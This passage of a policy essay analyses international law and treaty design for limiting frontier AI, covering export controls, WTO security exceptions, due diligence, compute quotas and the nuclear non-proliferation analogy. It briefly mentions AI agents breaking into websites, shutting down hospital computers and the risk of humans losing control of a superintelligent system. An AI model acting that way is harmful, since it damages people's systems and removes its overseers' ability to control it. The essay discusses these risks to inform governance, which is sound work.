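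The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's plan, which would widen the gap before anyone negotiated a limit. He argues that a larger American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global governance.

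A large American lead could help negotiations if it convinced Chinese leaders that they could not win the race. It would also let the United States slow down more safely, since nobody would be close enough to overtake it. But Amodei's plan gives China no assurance that Washington would still want an agreement once it was two years ahead. China would have to fall further behind first and then trust the Americans. Fist and colleagues want rules that do not put cautious countries at a disadvantage, but they also recommend extending the American lead.

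### Who could capture a world body?

Companies might use common limits to protect themselves from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei may be sincere and still prefer rules that his company can meet most easily.

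A world body would have trouble avoiding the influence of AI companies. It would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would have to restrain. Outside evaluators would help much more if the body, rather than the companies, chose and paid them. Narrow rules would also help, because a ban on models that assist in making biological weapons would give officials fewer chances to favour a company than licensing every large training run would.

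Powerful governments are another danger. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, an Executive Council would make the decisions, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect other states with influence over AI to join later, but want to keep the council small so that the treaty can change quickly. They are right that the treaty wouldn't work without these two countries. Yet nearly every other state would live under limits set by two rivals, who could raise them whenever it suited them both.

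Governments could also misuse a treaty's powers domestically. An official with a list of every large group of chips and every leading AI researcher could use it against a dissident's company as well as a dangerous laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They add that having no treaty would be worse, because one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. But that would require someone to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and they argue elsewhere that developers are not on track to do so.

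Nobody has explained convincingly how the limits would end. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could lift them after researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control, but leave the exact conditions open. Whoever judged whether the conditions had been met would decide when anyone could build more capable AI. A government content with its position could keep asking for more evidence, and inspectors whose jobs depended on the danger would have little reason to disagree.

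## Does international law give states a right to develop AI?

A government that wanted to keep such limits and their inspectors out would probably claim a legal right to develop AI. Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated in 1913. Applied to AI, his scheme gives four possible meanings. The country in the invented case, with its 20,000 H100s, shows how they differ:

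| Kind of right | Definition | What it would mean for that country |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | No rule forbids the state to act | It breaks no law by training its model |
| Claim to non-obstruction | Other states have a duty not to get in the way | The United States may not stop it from buying more chips |
| Claim to assistance | Other states have a duty to help | A richer state must supply chips, money or training |
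| Immunity | Nobody can impose new duties on the state without its consent | A treaty it never joined cannot limit its training runs |

A state can have a liberty to develop AI without having a claim to non-obstruction or assistance from other states, and it can have either claim without the other. If two countries want the last batch of chips from a factory, each is at liberty to buy it, and neither has to leave it for the other. The hypothesis to test is that states have a strong liberty to develop AI but only weak claims to non-obstruction and assistance, and that the liberty stops where AI threatens serious harm to other countries.

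### What a state is free to do

The rule of sovereign equality, in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, does not mention any particular activity. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it does not restrain other governments, and what counts as domestic can change. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), advised that this depends on the development of international relations. A government that ratified a treaty on training compute could no longer call its training runs a purely domestic matter.

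The *Lotus* case is a better foundation for the liberty. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule allowing the prosecution, but in 1927 the Permanent Court decided that France had to show a rule against it, because nobody may presume limits on a state's independence. By the same reasoning, anyone who says a country may not train a frontier model has to name the rule that forbids it.

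The *Lotus* case is weak support for the broad principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, because the judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided it. But the ICJ took a similar view in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, when it held that only rules a state has accepted can limit the level of its armaments. If states are that free to build up their armaments, a state is unlikely to need permission to build a data centre.

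States have not yet accepted such a rule for frontier AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding treaty on AI risks. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not specifically address the risk of extinction. Other treaties restrict some uses of AI. For example, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop biological weapons, with or without AI. Outside these areas, states have a strong liberty to develop AI.

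### Whether others may stand in the way

A state's liberty to develop AI does not oblige other states to make it possible. A government would need a claim against them, which it might try to base on the rule against intervention. This rule forbids states from coercing one another on matters each may decide freely, such as its economic system. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations applies the rule to economic pressure as well as force.

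The ICJ's judgment in the Nicaragua case makes it hard to show that economic coercion breaches the rule against intervention. The United States had cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent, stopped its aid and imposed a trade embargo. The Court declined to treat this as a breach of the rule, and said that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other specific duty requires it. It did find that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. But if stopping nearly all trade did not break the general rule, a ban on selling one kind of chip is unlikely to. A government would have a somewhat better case if the United States offered it chips only on condition that it dropped its Chinese suppliers, but it would still have to explain why this was worse than an embargo.

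The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974, comes closer to what China now asks for. Under Article 13, every state has the right to benefit from advances in science and technology, and all states should help developing countries get access to them. Article 32 forbids states to use economic measures to coerce one another into giving up their sovereign rights.

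Despite its name, this Charter is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. A resolution can still help prove a rule of customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICJ has treated states' adoption of the 1970 declaration as evidence of this belief. It repeated the point in its July 2025 opinion on climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025).

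The 1970 declaration passed without a vote. The 1974 Charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany, which owned much of the technology that other countries wanted, were among the six. In 1977 René-Jean Dupuy, the arbitrator in a dispute over Libya's nationalisation of two American companies' oil concessions, had to decide whether parts of the Charter had become customary law. He concluded that they had not, largely because the main industrial countries had rejected them. The same objection applies to technology, because a large majority of states cannot create a duty to supply it if the states that have it consistently refuse to accept that duty.

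### Do export controls break trade law?

Trade law offers a firmer claim because it rests on treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) not to restrict exports to one another through bans or licences, except in certain cases. They have also promised to treat each member's trade the same as any other's.

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first broad American chip controls, China requested consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO case. It invoked the rule on equal treatment, among others, and the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The Office of the US Trade Representative lists the dispute as pending on its page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. Jaffe (2026) notes that the United States had justified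 the controls on national security grounds.

The defence depends on Article XXI of the GATT. It allows a member to take three kinds of action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests": those concerning nuclear materials, those concerning trade in arms or in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to armed forces, and those taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

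The disagreement is over who judges whether one of these situations exists. The US government has long held that each state decides for itself, and in December 2022 it argued that the WTO was the wrong forum for national security disputes, according to National Law Review's *Chips Chatter*. WTO panels, which hear cases first, have taken another view. In 2019 a panel examining Russia's restrictions on goods passing through from Ukraine accepted that a state has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but it checked for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly become an emergency. The United States lost four attempts to justify its steel and aluminium tariffs under the exception, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts. The panels published all four reports three days before China filed its complaint about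 chips.

The United States has a better case on chips than on steel, because China's army can use advanced chips to train models, and the exception covers goods that supply armed forces indirectly. Its case is weaker where the controls go beyond military use. The rule on rented chips applies to any Chinese company, including one that recommends films, and the tariff on H200s looks more commercial than military. A panel could therefore accept some of the controls and reject others. The United States would struggle to justify them as a response to an emergency instead, because another panel found in December 2022 that its tensions with China over Hong Kong were not grave enough to count as one.

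Winning would probably achieve little for China. The losing side could leave the ruling without effect by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members. The United States has blocked new appointments. In early 2026 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 97th time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*. Even a ruling with full effect would protect China's trade in chips only as it would trade in other goods, without establishing a right to develop AI.

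### Whose right is the right to development?

Governments that want help with AI can appeal to the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 8 abstentions. But Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, explain that this right belongs to individuals and peoples, not to states. It entitles them to take part in development, contribute to it and enjoy it. Governments do have a right to make development policy, but the same sentence of the Declaration makes this a duty too and requires the policy to improve the well-being of the whole population.

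People can use the right to development against their own government. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty, gives this right to all peoples. In a decision made public in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated it by removing the Endorois, a community of herders, from their land to create a game reserve. If a government trained a frontier model for its security service while its clinics had no computers, the right to development would give the patients a stronger claim than the government.

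A government can answer that its people need someone to represent them abroad, and that the Declaration requires states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. That is a fair reading, but this duty does not oblige any particular state to provide anything specific. Kriebitz and colleagues add that the right to development has historically been more contested than other human rights, though a world conference reaffirmed it in 1993.

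The climate treaties show how to draft a stronger claim. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones. The ICJ read "shall" as legally binding and added that, although the agreement sets no amount, the support must be large enough to serve the agreement's aims, including its temperature goal. No treaty on AI contains a comparable promise. In the 2024 resolution that China proposed, the General Assembly only encouraged technology transfer on terms that both sides accept.

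### Binding a state without its consent

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the one that Scher and colleagues propose could not make a large training run unlawful for a country that did not join. Its members could still refuse to sell that country chips, unless they had promised otherwise in a trade agreement. They could not lawfully bomb its data centre, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. This ban on force protects a government that fears such a treaty more than any right to AI does.

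A state can acquire a new duty without agreeing to it in two ways. A rule of customary law binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming, so it can bind a country that said nothing. The Security Council can also give orders to any UN member if it finds a threat to peace, and the last clause of Article 2(7) of the UN Charter expressly allows it to enforce them. In December 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend its uranium enrichment, although Iran invoked its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the non-proliferation treaty. The Council could likewise order a country to stop training an AI model.

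Formally, even such an order rests on consent, since every member accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. But of the UN's 193 members, only the five permanent members of the Council can veto an order against themselves. The Council is therefore least able to restrain these five, which include the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are based.

### The duty not to harm other countries

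States also accept limits on their freedom at home when activities there harm people abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let others use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, but the smelter could keep operating under controls set by the tribunal.

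The second leading case arose in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ found in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. It based this duty partly on a general rule that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other countries' rights.

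In its climate opinion the Court extended the duty to harm that builds up from the conduct of many states, even when nobody can work out each state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail. The broader duty would matter for AI if the danger came from competition among several laboratories rather than from one of them.

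It is less certain that the duty covers AI at all. The Court was discussing environmental harm, and an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers causes harm of a different kind. Costa Rica holds that the duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm that people cause through digital technology. But in UN negotiations states have generally described such a duty in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, and scholars disagree about whether a binding rule exists. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

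The answer may depend on the type of harm, and the law is clearest about the physical disasters that advocates of common limits fear most. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to any industry, but only to harm through physical consequences. They would not cover the theft of a database, but they would probably cover an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, and they might cover an explosion at a chemical plant that AI agents had hacked.

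### What due diligence requires

The duty is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, a state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them against private companies as well as public bodies. It must also assess serious risks beforehand and, where necessary, notify and consult the countries that could be harmed.

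If this applied to frontier AI, the voluntary White House accord and the recommendations in China's AI Safety Governance Framework would probably not be enough. But neither government would have to accept foreign inspectors, because each state may normally choose its own means of prevention.

How much care is enough varies from state to state. Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) lists the main factors, including what a state knows, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the danger, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The ICJ likewise expects more of states with more money and expertise, and more of a state as it develops. A state that lacks the means to understand or act on the science may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. But limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether.

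The United States has the most frontier developers and can afford to test their models, so it would owe the greatest care. The middle-income country with 20,000 chips would owe less, though more than a country with none. It might have to test its model for dangerous abilities, secure the parameters against theft and warn its neighbours about any serious risk it found. It would not have to stop on the 145th day, because customary law sets no limit of 10²⁶ operations.

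When a standard varies in this way, companies that develop AI in one country and deploy it in others can move to wherever the rules are weakest, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. A company could put its most dangerous work in a country too poor to supervise it, and that country might not be breaking the law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives an example in which two companies also share control of the system. A company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open-weight model, and the chatbot gives wrong advice. The company is answerable under its own country's law, but the law has not settled what the American developer owes.

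Victims can also go uncompensated when everyone has been careful, because a state that did all it reasonably could to prevent a disaster broke no rule. The International Law Commission worked on this gap from 1978, according to a United Nations note on its history, and finished a set of principles on sharing such losses in 2006. Tran looks to other fields for models, including the treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, but doubts that rival powers will agree on a similar scheme for AI.

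### Is the harm foreseeable enough?

The duty arises only when there is a risk of significant harm, which the ICJ judges by probability and severity together. A small chance of disaster can therefore count, and the International Law Commission expressly included such cases in its definition of risk. The Court could rely on reports summarising a large body of settled science when it considered climate change, but nothing comparable exists for the worst dangers of AI. Tran describes their likelihood and causes as contested, and Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Whether the duty arises will probably depend on the danger in question.

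Break-ins by AI agents have been foreseeable at least since the OpenAI incidents of 2026. Just Security points out that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. But a government can know that such agents attack websites without being able to predict which ones they will attack. Showing that the harm is significant is harder. A long power cut in a large city would be significant, but a brief intrusion into a government portal may not be.

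Biological weapons are obviously severe enough, but how much a given model helps with them is disputed. A government might prefer not to find out, because once it knows that a model gives real help, it has to act. For environmental harm, the ICJ requires states to seek out the scientific information they need, so they can't avoid having to act by staying ignorant. The same requirement for AI would mean testing frontier models even where no domestic law demanded it.

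The hardest case is the risk that people lose control of a system much smarter than themselves. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They also quote China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". China would therefore find it awkward to deny that it knew of a possible danger.

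Druzin and colleagues' conclusion goes further than the legal authorities clearly allow. The ICJ said that a state fails in due diligence if it ignores plausible signs of a risk, but it was writing about the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite the WTO's Appellate Body, which observed in 1998 that outside environmental law the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". They also cite a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. Even if it does apply to AI, it does not determine what a state must do. Cass Sunstein has objected that the principle can forbid both regulation and inaction, because both carry risks. A court would be more likely to require testing, secure laboratories and emergency plans than a ban on superintelligence.

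The hypothesis therefore needs one correction. If the duty covers AI, the liberty to develop it is conditional on taking care as soon as a risk is foreseeable, not only once serious harm occurs.

### What would settle the question

The General Assembly could ask the ICJ whether the duty to prevent harm applies to AI, as it did with climate change. To make the request useful, the Assembly would need to name specific activities, such as training a model that its developer has reason to think it cannot control, and ask what care each requires. It could also ask whether a state may withhold AI chips from another for reasons other than security. The court's advisory opinion would not be binding, but governments would find it hard to ignore.

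The reaction to the ICJ's climate opinion suggests how states would respond to a similar opinion on AI. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the climate opinion and call on states to comply with their obligations. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) reports that the United States voted against, objecting that the Court's approach interfered with each state's right to manage its own energy policy. The United States would surely make the same objection about AI. A binding judgment against either of the leading AI states, the United States and the People's Republic of China, is unlikely because the ICJ needs both sides' consent to hear a case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it.

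A WTO panel could decide how far the security exception covers export controls on chips, but its ruling would settle little until the Appellate Body has judges again.

A treaty could settle all four meanings of the right for its parties. It would have to specify which AI they may develop freely and which they may not. To create a claim against obstruction, it would need a sentence such as "no party shall restrict the supply of AI chips to a party that complies with this agreement", a narrow exception for military use, and someone other than the supplier to decide when that exception applies. To create a claim to assistance, it would need the word "shall" and preferably a specific amount, which the Paris Agreement lacks. It would also have to state whether the parties could later lower the limit on development by majority vote, because a government that agreed to this would give up part of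 its immunity in advance.

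## Can one limit be fair to unequal states?

Before a government accepts a limit on its AI development, it will compare what it would lose with what others would lose. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations per training run would affect states very differently. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, its chips could complete about five runs of that size a day, though the real number would be much lower because most of the chips are busy with other work. A country with 20,000 chips would need 145 days to complete one.

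The parties could instead limit the total training each state does, but they would then have to agree on each state's share.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the parties permit 100 units of training compute a year and divide them among the 193 members of the United Nations:

| Rule | United States | China | The other 191 states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present shares | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Equal share for each state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
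| Shares by population | 4 | 17 | 79 |

The parties would disagree about the present shares before they got to fairness. The table uses Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of chips supplied, but its count of known clusters in May 2025 would give roughly 75, 15 and 10 units. A count by owner would give China even less, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. China's quota could therefore be from 5 to 15 units. Any government that expected such a treaty would also have a reason to buy chips before the count.

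Limits based on present shares would suit the United States, but most other states would refuse them because they turn a temporary lead into a legal entitlement. China, for example, would get only 14 per cent of the American quota. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which took a similar approach, Japan accepted 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage that the United States and Britain were each allowed. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

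An equal share for each state is the most literal application of sovereign equality, and it would take away 95 per cent of China's present share. Monaco, with about 40,000 people, would get as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The European Union's 27 members would have 14 units between them. Neither the United States nor China would sign, and people worried about safety should not want them to. If the 100 units represented all the AI chips in the world, each state's half unit would equal about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a run at the ceiling in four weeks. The rule would therefore permit all 193 states to carry out runs that only a few can carry out now.

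Dividing the units by population would favour India, which would get nearly 18, as well as most of Africa. China would also get more than it has now. The United States currently has about eighty times as much computing power per person as the countries outside the two leaders, and this rule would remove the difference. The United States would refuse to give up 94 per cent of its share. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are small and have invested heavily in AI, would object for similar reasons.

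States could make the last two rules more acceptable by trading their quotas. Countries with almost no computing power could sell their quotas to American companies and spend the money on clinics or smaller models. How the quotas were divided would then mainly determine who gets paid, and training would stay roughly where it is. But American companies would be paying other countries for permission to use chips they already own, and they would keep their lead.

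### How a limit on two states spreads to many

A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations may seem to concern mainly the United States and China, because few developers elsewhere can pay for a training run that large. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the run would take about 69 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

However, the parties would choose the ceiling because they feared what a model of that size could do, and developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. An ability that costs $140 million to reach today will cost about $1.7 million after four years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, and about $107,000 if it falls sixfold a year.

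To keep prohibiting that ability, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in the threefold case, or 7.7 × 10²² in the sixfold case. A national cluster of 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach the original ceiling, but only 36 days to reach the first of these lower ceilings and a little over two days to reach the second. A government that signed because the limit did not affect it could therefore have a laboratory that breaks the rule within a few years.

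The price of $2 an hour is now too low. H100s rented for just under that in January 2026, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian-language report. By October the transaction price was $2.74, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). At $2.74 the original run costs $190 million. The higher price changes the result far less than the uncertainty about how fast the requirement falls.

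### How fast the requirement falls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of roughly two to six times a year, but some estimates fall outside that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier paper that Gundlach worked on, finds about 2.1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5 from the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, and about nine for the most efficient developers.

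The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is a factor of about 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the field and finds that the estimates range from 1.1 to 300, including their margins of error. It gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Source | Yearly fall | Cost after four years of what costs $140 million today | H100s needed to do it in 100 days |
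|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | $21 million | 4,400 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | $7 million | 1,500 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | $930,000 | 190 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | $107,000 | 22 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | $14,000 | 3 |
| MIRI | 60× | $11 | Less than 1 |

The run takes about 29,000 H100s today. The $11 in the last row shows how unreliable it is to project a recent rate four years ahead, and is not a serious forecast.

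The researchers are partly measuring different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in training data, which may account for much of the progress. MIRI's estimate tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. This is more relevant to a treaty, because inspectors need to know the least compute that could produce a forbidden system. But all such estimates depend on a few models, whose training compute is often unknown, and on tests that developers may have trained their models to pass.

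The ceiling might itself slow the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older one at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose advantage grows with scale. If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from building larger models, and a limit on size would slow it. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³.

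A ceiling would do less to stop developers from improving their data or training small models on the outputs of large ones. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the computing power to train. As long as the leaders' existing models stay available, other developers can train small models on their outputs.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that a limit on training would eventually have to cover small clusters, and would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. A ban on efficiency research, like the one in MIRI's proposed treaty, would slow the spread of the ability to train dangerous models on less hardware.

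### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets an openly unequal limit. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I prohibits these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone. All other parties promise never to acquire them under Article II, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under Article III.

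The other parties got two promises in return. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA) protects the "inalienable right" of every party to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right applies "without discrimination", but states must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. Parties also agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible, with regard for the needs of developing countries. In Article VI, all parties, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no date.

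The five have kept the disarmament promise only in part. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, with 90 per cent of them in American and Russian hands, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But some states are now expanding their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian ones expired in February 2026. The ICJ advised in 1996 that states must hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued Britain over this duty. The Court dismissed the case in 2016 on the president's casting vote, without deciding whether Britain had broken its promise.

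### Iran and the limits of a right

The dispute over Iran is about what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. A power station needs uranium enriched to about 4 or 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran argues that a right to produce nuclear energy includes the right to enrich. American officials have long replied that the treaty does not mention enrichment, and that a state cannot rely on Article IV if it hides nuclear work from inspectors. Iran can complain of discrimination because Japan, Germany and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, though its opponents can point to its record of hiding nuclear work.

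A 2015 agreement settled the dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment for a time. Iran accepted an enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent for fifteen years in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level no ordinary power station needs.

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. By mid-November inspectors had had no access to the main sites for more than sixteen months, and the IAEA did not know what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). If Iran enriched it further, the uranium could be enough for up to ten weapons. Iran insists that it has met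 its obligations. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, citing the Associated Press, reported that Iran told the agency inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it.

Neither side has changed its view of the right. In October an Iranian envoy told the UN that no state could rewrite the treaty to undermine that right, according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. In November Qatar and Pakistan reportedly proposed a return to 3.67 per cent. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it was not discussing nuclear details at all, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

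The dispute also blocked the NPT's review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed text. The final draft included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The treaty remains in force, but its members last agreed on how to carry it out in 2010.

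### The states that stayed out

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology even though it had stayed out of the treaty and kept its weapons. States that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to get the same technology could reasonably doubt that they had gained anything by doing so.

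The treaty has done better at its main aim, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s, and today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty is generally credited with keeping the number down. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also played a part, so the treaty probably deserves only some of the credit.

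### What carries over to AI

The NPT shows that states will accept an unequal rule if it also keeps weapons away from their neighbours. Japan had more to fear from a nuclear-armed South Korea than from Britain's legal privileges. Many governments might likewise accept limits on AI that left the United States and China ahead, if the alternative was a dozen more countries building dangerous systems.

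The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows the danger of letting strong states meet their obligations last. The other parties gave up nuclear weapons when they joined, while the five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years later, the five still have their weapons, and the others have little means of making them disarm. An AI treaty that stopped newcomers immediately and asked the leaders to share or retire their models later would probably have the same result.

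Other parts of the comparison are weaker. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that most analyses stress the differences, including the large role of private companies in AI and the lack of agreement about its dangers. Governments had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima, but no comparable event has shown them what the most dangerous AI would do.

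The greatest difference between AI and nuclear energy is that civil and dangerous uses are much harder to separate in AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a power station never needs uranium enriched to 90 per cent. But an AI model that helps a hospital's engineers find and repair flaws in their software can, without modification, find the same flaws for a criminal. Models are also easy to copy, unlike uranium. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on an ordinary disk.

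An AI treaty that promised a right to "peaceful" AI, as Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear energy, would settle very little, because almost every developer could claim a peaceful purpose. A middle-income country training a model for hospitals and schools could do so truthfully. A better treaty would give each state the right to build anything below an agreed limit on ability or training compute, whatever its purpose. This would avoid disputes about purpose like the one between Iran and the United States over enrichment. But uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent is no closer to weapons grade than it was in 2015, whereas 10²⁵ operations can train a more capable model each year. If the parties kept lowering the compute limit to match, states would have the right to use less and less compute.

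### Different duties for different states

The climate treaties offer one way to treat unequal states fairly. In the UN climate convention of 1992, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all states have to act, but richer states that did more to cause the problem have to do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding emissions targets for industrialised countries and none for developing countries, including China and India.

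The lists soon became outdated. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 but still had no target. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound only the richer countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states dropped the two lists and let each country set its own target. Nearly every country joined, but the agreement does not require targets that are together strict enough to solve the problem.

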